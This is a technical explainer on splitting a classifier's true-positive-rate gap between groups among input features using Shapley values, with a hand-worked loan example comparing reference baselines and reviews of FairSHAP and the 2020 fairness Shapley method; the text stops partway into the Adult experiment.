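# Splitting a gap in true-positive rates among input features with Shapley values

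## The gap to be explained and the Shapley value

A classifier is a model that uses facts about a case, called input features, to assign one of two labels, such as "approve" or "refuse" for a loan application. Lenders, employers and hospitals use classifiers on people, and a classifier can find a smaller share of the deserving cases in one group, say women, than in another. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it, can be used to divide that difference among the input features, giving each a signed number. How much the model's owner can learn from these numbers depends on several choices the analyst makes before calculating them.

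### True-positive rates and equal opportunity

To measure a classifier, an auditor needs a set of people whose true outcome is on record. Comparing the record with the model's labels sorts these people into four cells, known together as the confusion matrix:

| | Model's label: positive | Model's label: negative |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded outcome: positive | true positives (TP) | false negatives (FN) |
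| Recorded outcome: negative | false positives (FP) | true negatives (TN) |

The people in the upper row are the actual positives, whatever the model predicts for them. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of actual positives that the classifier labels positive:

$$\text{TPR} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

The false-positive rate is the corresponding share of the lower row, FP / (FP + TN). If a positive is someone who repays a loan, the TPR is the share of repaying borrowers whom the model would approve, and its calculation excludes borrowers who default.

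The TPR gap is one group's TPR minus the other's, with its sign kept. The attribute that defines the groups, such as sex or race, is the sensitive feature, and it may or may not be among the model's inputs. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, gave the name equal opportunity to the condition that the gap is zero. With Ŷ for the predicted label, Y for the true label and A for the group, the condition reads:

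$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=1) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=1)$$

Demographic parity, an older criterion, requires equal approval rates across groups regardless of true outcome, so even a perfect classifier can violate it when the groups repay at different rates. Equalised odds is stricter than equal opportunity because it requires equal false-positive rates as well as equal TPRs.

### Why the gap does not show where to look

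An auditor can compute the TPR gap from the true label, the predicted label and the group, without using the input features. Hardt and colleagues call such measures "oblivious" and constructed two cases to show how much these measures miss.

In one case the model's score is the sum of two inputs. One is a stand-in for group membership, such as the languages a person speaks at home. The other, such as a record of financial activity, is related to the group only through the true outcome. In the second case the score is a single input, such as wealth, which differs between the groups and directly predicts repayment. Hardt and colleagues chose the probability distributions so that outcome, group and score have the same joint distribution in both cases. Any approval threshold therefore produces the same TPR gap in both.

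The first owner could drop the stand-in and keep the financial record, which on its own gives equal TPRs at every threshold. The second owner cannot do this, because wealth is the model's only input. The main reason to attempt a decomposition is that scoring subsets of features reveals this difference. However, Hardt and colleagues point out that the third input can equal the sum of the other two, so the same score can be written in either form. An analyst would then report two shares for one form and one share for the other, although the same people are approved under both. Which form describes the score better depends on what the inputs mean and on what causes what.

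Leaving the sensitive feature out of the model does not settle the question either, because other inputs, known as proxies, can carry the same information. *On Explaining Unfairness* (Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues, 2024) gives zip codes as a proxy for race and résumé keywords as a proxy for gender. The overview treats finding the causes of unfairness and measuring it as separate tasks. Most of the work it covers on explaining unfairness examines what would have to change about a person for the model to label them differently, and only a couple of methods use Shapley values.

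### Features as players

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953 in cooperative game theory, the study of what groups of players can achieve together. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes it as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition that forms at random. One example is a market in gloves, where a matched pair sells for a dollar and a single glove is worthless. If one player holds a right glove and another a left glove, whoever joins second adds the full dollar. The two orders are equally likely, so each player's value is half a dollar.

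Economists applied the Shapley value to income inequality. In *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis*, Shorrocks (2013) gave a general framework for dividing an inequality measure among contributing factors. In *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025) recommend this method wherever factors interact, because the effect of switching factors off one at a time then depends on the order.

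For a classifier, the players are the input features. A coalition is a subset S of the features that the analyst treats as present while treating the rest as absent. The value function v gives each coalition a number, and here that number is the TPR gap when only the features in S are present:

$$v(S) = \text{TPR}_a(S) - \text{TPR}_b(S)$$

The people in the test data stay the same throughout, and so do their groups and true outcomes. Only the information behind the predictions changes. With d features there are 2^d coalitions, from the empty one, ∅, to the full set N, whose value is the gap the auditor observed. The Shapley value of feature i, its share of the gap, is

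$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change in the TPR gap when feature i joins coalition S. The fraction in front is the probability that, if all d features join one at a time in random order, exactly the members of S come before i. Of the d! possible orders, |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! satisfy this, because the features before i can be ordered in |S|! ways and those after it in (d − |S| − 1)! ways. With three features, the weight is 1/3 when i joins the empty coalition, 1/6 when it joins either one of the other features alone, and 1/3 when it joins both. Each coalition size has the same total weight, divided equally among the coalitions of that size.

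Each added feature doubles the amount of computation. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) consider the exact sum generally infeasible to compute for more than about 20 features. Analysts then average over a random sample of feature orders instead.

### The four axioms

The usual argument for these weights is a uniqueness theorem. Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies a short list of requirements for every possible value function. Modern accounts, such as Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, include these four:

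- Efficiency: the shares add up to the full coalition's value minus the empty coalition's value, so no part of the change in the TPR gap goes unassigned.
- Symmetry: two features that change the gap by the same amount whenever they join the same coalition receive equal shares, so two interchangeable proxies split their joint effect evenly.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes the gap, whichever coalition it joins, receives zero, and this includes a feature that matters a great deal to the predictions but always moves both groups' TPRs equally.
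- Additivity: the shares for the sum of two value functions are the sums of the separate shares, so a feature's share of the gap equals its contribution to one group's TPR minus its contribution to the other's.

Shapley's own list of axioms was shorter. The *Shapley value* entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives three, and its version of efficiency already covers players who add nothing.

Additivity lets an analyst split a feature's share of the gap into its contributions to the two groups' rates, which can look very different. *Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) illustrates this with acceptance rates. Income might raise acceptance for both men and women, but more for men, while marital status might raise it for men and lower it for women. Both features would have a positive share of the gap between men and women, but reducing the role of income would lower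 acceptance for everybody, whereas reducing the role of marital status would raise it for women. Additivity holds only for the signed gap, because an absolute difference is not one group's rate minus the other's. An analyst who takes the absolute value for each coalition therefore can't split the shares this way.

Efficiency follows from the order in which features join. Take any single order and write down the change in the gap at each step. The value after one step is the value before the next, so all the intermediate values cancel and the changes add up to v(N) − v(∅). This is true of every order, and therefore of the average over orders:

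$$\sum_{i \in N} \phi_i = v(N) - v(\varnothing)$$

The shares add up to the observed gap only when v(∅) is zero. This holds if the model without any features gives everyone the same label or the same chance of approval, because both groups then have the same expected TPR. Game theorists usually set v(∅) to zero by convention, but Amri-Jouidel and colleagues note that an empty feature set does not automatically mean a zero payoff for a classifier, so the analyst has to choose a baseline. For binary classification, they mention the proportion of positives in the data as a possible baseline. If an analyst used each group's own proportion, the starting gap would be non-zero wherever those proportions differ, and the shares would explain only the difference between the starting gap and the observed one.

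Shares can also be negative. If the analyst orders the groups so that the gap is positive, a positive share widens the gap and a negative one offsets part of it. Audoly and colleagues warn that reading a contribution as a proportion of the total can mislead when some contributions are negative. A small TPR gap can easily be what remains when two large shares nearly cancel.

### Three decisions the formula leaves open

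The uniqueness theorem applies to a given value function but doesn't determine which one to use, and a trained classifier has no defined TPR when only some of its inputs are known. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found that different ways of setting up the game give such different results that they considered the uniqueness argument meaningless as a defence of any one of them. They studied individual predictions, but the objection applies directly to a TPR gap, which is computed from many predictions.

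One decision is which reference baseline to use, meaning the point, sample or random classifier that stands in for absent features. It might be a row of zeros, an average applicant, or a sample of real applicants. Sarpong and Commey show the effect of this choice with a model that multiplies two inputs. The credit splits evenly if both inputs are zero in the reference, but it all goes to the second input if the first already has its final value there. Both splits are correct, but for different comparisons. The next section works through the same effect for a TPR gap, using a loan classifier small enough to calculate by hand.

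The analyst also has to decide how to produce a prediction when features are missing. Marginal removal fills in the missing features with values drawn from the reference, regardless of the features present. It is simple and keeps the original model, but it can produce impossible cases, such as a 22-year-old with thirty years of employment. The training data may contain no such cases. For classifiers, the analyst can average the scores over many draws and then apply the approval threshold, or apply the threshold to each draw and average the labels. These two methods can give different TPRs.

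Conditional removal fills in the absent features with values that fit the features present, so a young applicant receives a plausible work history. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that this requires the distribution of the absent features given the present ones, which is usually unknown and has to be approximated. Covert and colleagues favour conditional removal because, given the true distribution of the data, it is the only way to extend a model to subsets of its inputs that is consistent with the rules of probability. Sundararajan and Najmi object that it can give credit to a feature the model never uses, because that feature is correlated with one the model does use. In their test on diabetes data, a linear model used only three of ten inputs, and conditional removal still gave the other seven non-zero attributions. This does not violate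 the dummy axiom, because the axiom applies to the value function, which under conditional removal can depend on a correlated feature even when the model does not.

They also found the method fragile when data are sparse. If each of a person's values occurs nowhere else in the data, fixing any one of them identifies that person. The first feature added then gets all the credit, and averaging over the possible orders gives every feature an equal attribution. The two forms of removal agree in general only if the features are independent of one another. The choice between them seems to depend on what an auditor wants to know. Marginal removal suits asking how a fixed model uses its inputs, and conditional removal suits asking what information the inputs carry.

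Removal by retraining avoids filling in values for missing features. The analyst trains a new model on each coalition's features alone and measures that model's TPR gap, so every prediction comes from a model trained on exactly the features it receives. This requires up to 2^d training runs. Also, as Covert and colleagues observe, predictions for the smaller subsets do not come from the original model. The shares therefore describe how the gap changes when the learning procedure is given different features, and the model already in use supplies only the full coalition's value.

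The last decision is how much weight to give each coalition. Removing each feature once from the full model puts all the weight on a single comparison. Covert and colleagues warn that correlated features can then each score near zero even if they matter a great deal as a group, because the remaining features make up for the one removed. The Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting power, gives every coalition the same weight. It satisfies symmetry, dummy and additivity but not efficiency, so the features' shares need not add up to the gap. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) argues that the four Shapley axioms are often too restrictive for explaining models and proposes a variant that can incorporate causal knowledge about the features.

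A share therefore describes the game that the analyst chose and is not by itself a cause. Sarpong and Commey separate attribution from causal analysis, the study of how a prediction would change if someone intervened on a feature. Most attribution methods measure associations relative to a reference, and they support causal conclusions only under assumptions about how the data arose. Studies seldom state these assumptions. Suppose income has a large positive share of a TPR gap under marginal removal. Then giving this model the applicants' real incomes widens the gap, on average over the orders in which features can join. A lender who deletes income and retrains may see the gap shrink by much less than that share, or grow, because the new model can rely more on a postcode or job title that carries much of the same information.

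## A loan classifier worked by hand, with four reference baselines

Suppose a lender's model reads two facts about each applicant. The first input, x1, is 1 if the applicant's income is above a set level and 0 otherwise. The second, x2, is 1 if the applicant has no missed payments on record and 0 otherwise. The model approves an applicant only if both inputs are 1, and it does not read the applicant's group. An auditor has records for 100 actual positives, people who would repay, in each of two groups:

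| Inputs (x1, x2) | Model's label | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | approve | 80 | 50 |
| (1, 0) | refuse | 10 | 10 |
| (0, 1) | refuse | 10 | 40 |

The TPR is 0.8 in group A and 0.5 in group B, so the gap is 0.3. In group A, 90 people have the required income, compared with 60 in group B. Each group has 90 people with a clean payment record, but the Shapley value attributes the whole gap to income for only some of the reference baselines.

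### The value of each coalition

Under marginal removal, the analyst fills an absent input with a value drawn from the reference. The calculation below averages the model's labels over many draws. Let r be the share of the reference with x2 = 1, q the share with x1 = 1, and s the share with both.

Take the coalition that contains only x1. Each person keeps their own income and receives a payment record from the reference. Ninety of the 100 people in group A have the required income, and a fraction r of the draws gives them a clean record, so group A's TPR is 0.9r. Group B's is 0.6r by the same reasoning. The other rows follow in the same way:

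| Features present | TPR, group A | TPR, group B | TPR gap, v |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | s | s | 0 |
| x1 | 0.9r | 0.6r | 0.3r |
| x2 | 0.9q | 0.9q | 0 |
| x1 and x2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Two features can join in only two orders, so the Shapley formula reduces to the average of two changes:

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[0.3r - 0] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[0.3 - 0] = 0.15 + 0.15r$$

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[0 - 0] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[0.3 - 0.3r] = 0.15 - 0.15r$$

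The shares add up to 0.3 whatever r is. q and s drop out because each moves both groups' TPRs by the same amount. The reference affects the split only through how many of its members have a clean payment record.

### Why x2 has a share at all

A clean record is equally common in both groups, and x2 on its own produces no gap. But x2 still receives a positive share for every r below 1, because its effect depends on x1. A clean record can lead to approval only for someone who also has the required income, and 90 people in group A have that income, compared with 60 in group B.

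With r = 0.6, for example, the coalition of x1 alone gives TPRs of 0.54 for group A and 0.36 for group B. Adding the real payment records, x2, raises the TPRs to 0.80 and 0.50, so the gap widens by 0.12, from 0.18 to 0.30. In the other order, x2 is added first and doesn't change the gap. The share of x2 is the average of 0.12 and 0, which is 0.06.

The Shapley value therefore splits the effect of the interaction between the two inputs, and the reference determines the size of that effect. If nobody in the reference has a clean record, x1 produces no gap unless x2 is also included. If everybody has one, x1 produces the full gap alone and x2's share is zero.

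x2 still gets a small share when 90% of the reference's records are clean, as in each group. Replacing the random draws with the real payment records lowers both TPRs, from 0.81 to 0.80 in group A and from 0.54 to 0.50 in group B, because the random draws spread missed payments evenly over all incomes, whereas in the data everyone with a missed payment has the required income. Group B loses 0.03 more than group A, and half of that, 0.015, goes to x2. A feature can therefore get a positive share whether it raises both groups' rates or lowers them.

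### Four references compared

| Reference | r | Gap with no features present | Share of x1 | Share of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-zero point | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| All applicants | 0.6 (assumed) | 0 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Pooled actual positives | 0.9 | 0 | 0.285 | 0.015 |
| Each group's own actual positives | 0.9 in both | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

The all-zero point is an imaginary applicant with a low income and a missed payment, a combination that no actual positive in either group has. The even split also depends on the coding of the lender's file. If the file had recorded a missed payment as 1 and a clean record as 0, the model would approve the same people, but the all-zero applicant would have a clean record, r would be 1, and income would receive the whole 0.3.

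*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) argues that tabular data rarely contain a neutral reference point, so choosing zero, the mean or the median can change an attribution fundamentally. In the loan data, the median actual positive is (1, 1), which again assigns the whole gap to income. The mean is (0.75, 0.9), which describes no possible applicant, so two rules that make the same decision for every real applicant can still split the gap differently when the mean is the baseline. If the rule requires x2 to be exactly 1, 0.9 fails and the shares are equal. If the rule instead multiplies the inputs and approves any product above one half, 0.9 passes and income receives the whole gap.

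The second reference is a sample of everyone who applies, including people who would default. Suppose 60% of them have a clean record. Income then receives 0.24 and payment history 0.06. The third reference pools the 200 actual positives, of whom 180 have a clean record, and payment history's share falls to 0.015. Including defaulters in the reference thus quadruples payment history's share, although the TPR excludes defaulters. This seems a good reason to prefer the pooled actual positives for explaining a TPR gap. A lender who wants to know how much a real payment record adds to the model, compared with a typical applicant's record, could still reasonably choose all applicants.

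With separate references, the analyst fills in missing inputs for group A from group A's actual positives and for group B from group B's. When no features are present, each person receives the inputs of a random actual positive from their own group, so the TPRs are 0.8 and 0.5 and the full gap of 0.3 is already there. With either feature alone, the TPRs are 0.81 and 0.54, a gap of 0.27. With both, the gap returns to 0.3. Each feature lowers the gap by 0.03 when it joins first and raises it by 0.03 when it joins second, so both shares are zero.

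The zeros would appear for any model, however unfair, with any number of features. Suppose a person keeps the features in S and takes the rest from a random member of the same group's actual positives. Swapping the two people changes nothing on average, so S and its complement always have the same value. Each order of joining can be paired with its reverse. If feature i joins S in one order, it joins the complement of S ∪ {i} in the other, and the two changes in value are equal and opposite. Each feature's changes therefore average to zero over all orders.

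A related choice is to use all applicants in each group, including defaulters, as that group's reference. The empty coalition's value is then the difference between the groups' overall approval rates, which demographic parity requires to be zero. The shares would add up to only the TPR gap minus the approval-rate gap. An analyst might occasionally want this result, but could easily mistake it for a decomposition of the TPR gap itself.

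In general, a reference common to both groups makes the empty coalition's gap zero, so the shares add up to the observed gap. If the model uses the sensitive feature, that feature must be absent from the empty coalition too. An analyst who keeps each person's real sex or race in every coalition can start from a non-zero gap even with a common reference. Random classifiers, covered in a later section, are another way to start from zero.

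Even with a common reference, the analyst must still choose between averaging labels and averaging scores. In the example with r = 0.6, a person with the required income and an unknown payment record has an average score of 0.6. If the analyst applies a threshold of one half to that average, the model approves everyone with the required income. The gap for x1 alone becomes 0.3 instead of 0.18, and x1 receives the whole gap instead of 0.24. Averaging labels seems safer for a TPR gap, because thresholding the average score makes the shares jump from an even split to x1 receiving the whole gap as r rises past one half.

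Methods other than the Shapley value are also sensitive to the reference. The loan model is the product of its two inputs, the same function that Sarpong and Commey used to explain a single prediction. They also applied integrated gradients, which adds up a model's slope along a straight line from the reference to the case, and found that its split depended on the reference too.

### The training population as reference

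Analysts usually draw the reference from the lender's training data. This sample consists of real people and can be drawn without knowing the model's decisions. The shares then measure how far people's actual inputs move the gap from the one the model would produce with typical inputs.

According to *RelShap* (2026), it makes a negligible difference whether the reference is the training data or the full data set, as long as the two have similar distributions. The paper sees a large shift between the reference and the training data as the problem. In the loan example, changing the reference from all applicants to actual positives is such a shift, since r rises from 0.6 to 0.9. Whoever picks the reference sample can change the share of the gap attributed to a sensitive feature, so an auditor should pick the sample.

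Even a properly drawn sample adds some noise. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, studied how much explanations change when an analyst repeats the same procedure. SHAP is the most widely used family of methods for explaining single predictions with Shapley values. In one of their cases, a model trained on German credit data refused an applicant with high confidence. The main reasons given in one run were the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. In a second run, on the same model and applicant, they were savings, checking account status and credit history.

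The main experiments used 100 reference rows, a common size in SHAP's tutorials. Hwang and colleagues do not attribute all the variation to the reference rows, because their software also sampled coalitions, which they could not fully control. They found that summarising the reference by a few cluster centres made the results steadier but could move them far from the results for the full training data. They regard the reference distribution as part of the definition of the Shapley value, so changing the reference changes the value being estimated, and steadier results are of little use if they no longer estimate the intended value.

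The loan example suggests that a group gap may be less fragile than a single explanation. A random sample of 100 applicants from a population with r = 0.6 would typically have an r within about 0.05 of that value, which would move each share by less than 0.01. That movement is small compared with the difference between the references in the table, but with dozens of correlated inputs, the sampling noise could well change the order of the smaller shares. Testing more people would not remove this noise if they all share the same reference sample. The analyst needs either more reference rows or repeated samples with a report of how much the shares vary.

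### Contrasting cases

A refused applicant usually wants to know what separates them from people who got the loan, and a comparison with the average applicant may not tell them. In *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, Albini, Long and colleagues (2022) argue that the choice of reference should depend on the question being asked. Comparing a person with the full training set shows why their score differs from the typical score. Analysts also use the training cases with the opposite true label, or those with the opposite prediction. Either set is the same for everyone in a given class, even people who have little in common with the cases in it. A customer with a new account and no mortgage learns little from a comparison with long-standing customers who own their homes.

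Counterfactual SHAP gives each refused applicant a separate reference made up of the most similar people the model approves. It also reports whether the applicant's value for each feature is above or below the reference average, because a Shapley value alone does not show whether the applicant should raise or lower that feature.

Albini and colleagues tested Counterfactual SHAP on home equity credit lines, Lending Club loans and wine ratings, using 100 neighbours per case. They simulated changing only the features with the largest shares until the model's decision flipped, and measured the size of the change by how far each feature had to move through the population's percentiles. The score was the percentage of cases in which Counterfactual SHAP led to a smaller change than a rival reference did, minus the percentage in which it led to a larger one.

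The strongest competing baseline used all training cases with the opposite prediction. When only one feature could be changed, Counterfactual SHAP was 1.0 point behind this baseline on the home equity data and 7.8 behind on Lending Club, but 7.9 ahead on wine. With five features it was ahead on all three, by 6.4, 17.1 and 9.7 points. The results depended a good deal on the number of neighbours. With a single neighbour and five features, the method was 31.7 points behind on the home equity data, and with 1,000 neighbours it was 37.0 behind on wine.

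However, the test does not isolate the effect of the reference. Counterfactual SHAP used directions of change worked out for each person, while the other methods used one direction per feature for everyone, taken from correlations in the training data. Some of Counterfactual SHAP's advantage may come from its better directions.

Contrasting cases explain single decisions, but the idea also applies to a TPR gap, because a group's TPR is below 1 only when some actual positives are refused. In the loan example every approved person is (1, 1), so using approved people as the common reference means r = 1. Against that reference, income lowers the TPR by 0.1 in group A and by 0.4 in group B, and payment history lowers it by 0.1 in each. Income's share of the gap is therefore 0.3, and payment history's is 0. This matches the table of applicants, where group B has 30 more people than group A refused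 for low income and the same number refused for a missed payment.

It would be a mistake to go further and give every actual positive their own contrasting reference, replacing the absent inputs of approved people with those of refused people, and vice versa. The empty coalition would then reverse every decision. Group A's TPR would start at 0.2 and group B's at 0.5, a gap of −0.3, so the shares would have to add up to 0.6, twice the gap the auditor observed. Additivity can also fail because, as Albini and colleagues acknowledge, a reference that depends on the model's decisions changes when the model does. The shares for the sum of two models therefore need not equal the sum of their separate shares.

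### Matched members of the other group

A third approach compares each person with a similar person in the other group. *FairSHAP* (Bian et al., 2026) uses this comparison to edit training data. The method splits the data by the sensitive feature, then matches each person with the nearest member of the other group who has the same true label. For example, it matches a man who repaid with a similar woman who repaid. It then uses the matched person's values for absent features.

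The quantity that FairSHAP divides among the features is not the TPR gap. It is "discriminative risk", the absolute change in the model's output for one person when only the sensitive feature changes:

$$L_{DR}(f, x) = |f(\check{x}, A=0) - f(\check{x}, A=1)|$$

Here x̌ stands for the person's other features. Wherever a feature's share of this risk is at least 0.05, FairSHAP replaces the person's value with the matched person's. It does this for both groups, combines the edited data and trains a new model on it. Bian and colleagues chose an individual measure, arguing that Shapley values apply only to individual cases. That reason is weak, because the Shapley formula accepts any value function, including a gap between groups.

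They tested the method on five data sets, with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, as the classifier and five-fold cross-validation. For some data sets the test covered both sex and race. The table gives the average absolute TPR gap for the original model, for the model trained on FairSHAP's edited data, and for a model trained without the sensitive feature:

| Data and sensitive feature | Original | FairSHAP | Sensitive feature dropped |
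|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, sex | 0.1287 | 0.1126 | 0.1524 |
| COMPAS (criminal defendants), sex | 0.1243 | 0.0985 | 0.0842 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.1438 | 0.1568 | 0.2024 |
| Adult (census income), sex | 0.0735 | 0.0393 | 0.0678 |
| Adult, race | 0.0808 | 0.0287 | 0.0864 |
| Census Income KDD, sex | 0.0012 | 0.0006 | 0.0008 |
| Default credit, sex | 0.0348 | 0.0216 | 0.0244 |

The gap fell in six of the seven comparisons and rose for race in COMPAS. Only the two reductions on the Adult data were larger than the standard deviation across the five folds, so the others could be noise. The edits changed at most about 1.6% of the training values, and accuracy never fell by more than one percentage point.

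To test whether the Shapley values mattered, Bian and colleagues compared FairSHAP with a version that kept the matching but chose at random which feature values to replace. On Adult, with sex as the sensitive feature, the random version left a gap of 0.0761, slightly above the original, so choosing edits by their Shapley values seems to matter there. On German credit, however, replacing feature values at random without any matching reduced the gap to 0.0972, further than FairSHAP did. When the classifier was a support vector machine, FairSHAP increased the gap on German credit from 0.0929 to 0.1138.

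The theory gives limited support for using the method on TPR gaps. Bian and colleagues prove that replacing the selected features lowers a person's discriminative risk by the sum of those features' shares, up to an error from interactions between features. The error shrinks with the square of the distance between the matched people, but the proof assumes a smooth model, and the output of a set of decision trees changes in steps. Another theorem relates discriminative risk to demographic parity, but none relates it to equal opportunity, so the evidence that the method reduces TPR gaps comes from the experiments.

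The loan model has a TPR gap of 0.3, but every applicant's discriminative risk is zero. The applicant's group is not an input to the model, so changing the group changes no prediction. FairSHAP would therefore make no edits, and the gap would remain.

An auditor could instead keep the matched reference and divide the TPR gap itself, but this also fails in the example. Every combination of inputs among group A's actual positives also occurs among group B's, so each person's nearest match has identical inputs. Filling in absent inputs from the match therefore changes nothing. Every coalition, including the empty one, has a gap of 0.3, and both shares are zero. The groups differ in how many people have each combination of inputs, and matching removes that difference from the comparison.

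Drawing at random from the other group's actual positives, without matching, restores the difference but counts it twice. For the empty coalition, group A then has group B's TPR and vice versa, so the gap is −0.3. Income receives 0.57 and payment history 0.03, exactly twice their shares under the pooled reference.

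## Explaining a fixed model without retraining: the 2020 fairness Shapley values

In *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning* (2020), Begley, Schwedes and colleagues proposed using Shapley values to divide a fairness gap between groups among a model's input features. The method leaves the trained model unchanged and uses marginal removal for absent features, so an auditor only needs to be able to run the model on new rows of data. Most of the paper is about demographic parity, and an appendix gives the version for TPR gaps.

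Dimanov and colleagues showed earlier in 2020 that a model's owner can retrain it so that the sensitive feature's importance to its predictions almost disappears while the predictions barely change. That importance is therefore an unreliable measure of fairness, so Begley and colleagues wanted shares that add up to the gap itself.

### Weighting each person's score

Let f(x) be the model's score for a person with inputs x, meaning its estimated probability that the person is a positive. An ordinary Shapley explanation divides one person's score among the features. For a TPR gap, Begley and colleagues first multiply the score by a weight that depends on the person's group, a:

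$$g_a(x) = \begin{cases} +\dfrac{f(x)}{P(a=0 \mid y=1)} & \text{if } a = 0 \\[2ex] -\dfrac{f(x)}{P(a\neq 0 \mid y=1)} & \text{if } a \neq 0 \end{cases}$$

Suppose the data contain 400 actual positives, of whom 300 are men (group 0) and 100 are women. The calculation multiplies each man's score by 4/3 and each woman's by −4. The men's weights add up to 400 and the women's to −400, so the two groups count equally. Each weight depends on the person's actual sex, even when the calculation replaces the sex recorded among the inputs.

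For each person, a coalition's value is the average of g under marginal removal. The Shapley formula turns these coalition values into a value for each feature, and the average of a feature's values over all actual positives is its share of the gap.

The replacement values come from the whole data set, like the all-applicants reference in the loan example. Begley and colleagues considered conditional removal more natural, but used marginal removal because it was more common in the literature.

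### Why the shares add up to the gap

When all features are present, everyone has their real score. Averaging g over the actual positives gives

$$P(a=0 \mid y=1)\,\frac{E[f(x) \mid a=0, y=1]}{P(a=0 \mid y=1)} \;-\; P(a\neq 0 \mid y=1)\,\frac{E[f(x) \mid a\neq 0, y=1]}{P(a\neq 0 \mid y=1)}$$

The probabilities cancel, which leaves one group's mean score minus the other's. As in the loan example, a reference common to both groups makes the empty coalition's value zero. By efficiency,

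$$\sum_i \phi_i = E[f(x) \mid a=0, y=1] - E[f(x) \mid a\neq 0, y=1]$$

Begley and colleagues also divide the model's accuracy among the features. This leaves an offset, because a model without any information still gets some labels right. In a gap, the offset is the same for both groups and cancels. Conditional removal gives the same total, since it changes neither the full coalition nor the empty one.

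The appendix calls the case restricted to actual positives "equality of odds", but the condition it describes is equal opportunity. Applying the same formula to actual negatives, with the model's probability of a negative in place of f, divides the gap in true-negative rates.

Each person's weight is the same for every coalition, so additivity allows a shortcut. An analyst can calculate ordinary Shapley values for each actual positive, average them within each group and subtract. In the loan example, suppose 70% of all applicants have the required income, 60% have a clean payment record and 50% have both. The model approves half of all applicants, so each person's values add up to their label (1 for approval, 0 for refusal) minus 0.5:

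| | Label or TPR | Income | Payment history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with inputs (1, 1) | 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Person with inputs (1, 0) | 0 | 0.05 | −0.55 |
| Person with inputs (0, 1) | 0 | −0.60 | 0.10 |
| Average, group A | 0.8 | 0.105 | 0.195 |
| Average, group B | 0.5 | −0.135 | 0.135 |
| Group A minus group B | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

The last row matches the shares calculated earlier from the coalitions. An auditor who already has SHAP values for a model can therefore get the shares of the gap with almost no extra computation. But the SHAP values have to be for the predicted probability or label. Software for tree models often computes them for log-odds instead, and averaging those values would split a gap in log-odds.

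### Mean scores and thresholded decisions

Begley and colleagues interpret the two mean scores as expected TPRs. This is correct for a classifier that samples its labels from the score, so that a person scored 0.7 has a 70% chance of approval. Some methods for training fair models produce such randomised classifiers. But a lender would usually approve everyone above a threshold, and then the mean score among actual positives is not the TPR.

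The mean-score gap is itself a fairness measure. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) introduced the term "balance for the positive class" for the condition that actual positives have the same average score in each group. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) defined a group's generalised false-negative rate as one minus the average score of its actual positives. This equals the ordinary false-negative rate if the model outputs only 0 or 1.

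Suppose each group has two actual positives. The model scores them 0.55 and 0.55 in one group, and 0.9 and 0.2 in the other. The mean score is 0.55 in both groups, so the shares add up to zero. But at a threshold of 0.5, the model approves both people in the first group and only one in the second, so the TPRs are 1.0 and 0.5. If the model had a single input, that input's share would be zero despite the TPR gap of 0.5.

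The mean-score gap among actual positives can also be larger than the TPR gap. Suppose a model gives everyone their own group's overall rate of positives, say 0.3 in one group and 0.1 in the other. Pleiss and colleagues use this kind of model as an example of a calibrated score that carries no information about individuals. (A score is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the people scored 0.3 turn out to be positives.) The mean-score gap is 0.2, but at a threshold of 0.5 the model approves nobody, so both TPRs are zero and there is no TPR gap.

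To fix this, the analyst can explain the decision instead of the score, replacing f(x) with

$$D(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f(x) \geq c \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where c is the threshold. The derivation above did not depend on f being a probability, so the weights still cancel and the empty coalition's value is still zero. The shares now add up to the actual TPR gap, which is 0.5 in the example with two people per group. The analyst has to apply the threshold to each filled-in row before averaging. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) makes the same substitution to define a thresholded version of equal opportunity.

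The drawback is that small errors in the score can change decisions near the threshold. If retraining lowered the two scores of 0.55 to 0.45, the mean-score gap would fall only from 0 to −0.1, but the TPR gap would fall from 0.5 to −0.5. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* suggests smooth approximations to the threshold but leaves them to future work. For a lender that uses a fixed threshold, the large change in the TPR gap reflects a real change in outcomes, because two people who would have got loans no longer do. Explaining the decision therefore seems the better default, and the mean-score shares are useful for checking whether the result depends on a few borderline cases.

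### The Adult experiment

Begley and colleagues tested their method on the Adult data, taken from the 1994 US census, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. After removing incomplete rows, they had 45,222 people and 12 features, including age, education, occupation, weekly hours, marital status and sex, which was the sensitive feature. The model was a neural network with one hidden layer of 50 units. With 4,096 possible coalitions, they estimated the Shapley values by Monte Carlo sampling, drawing coalitions and replacement rows at random.

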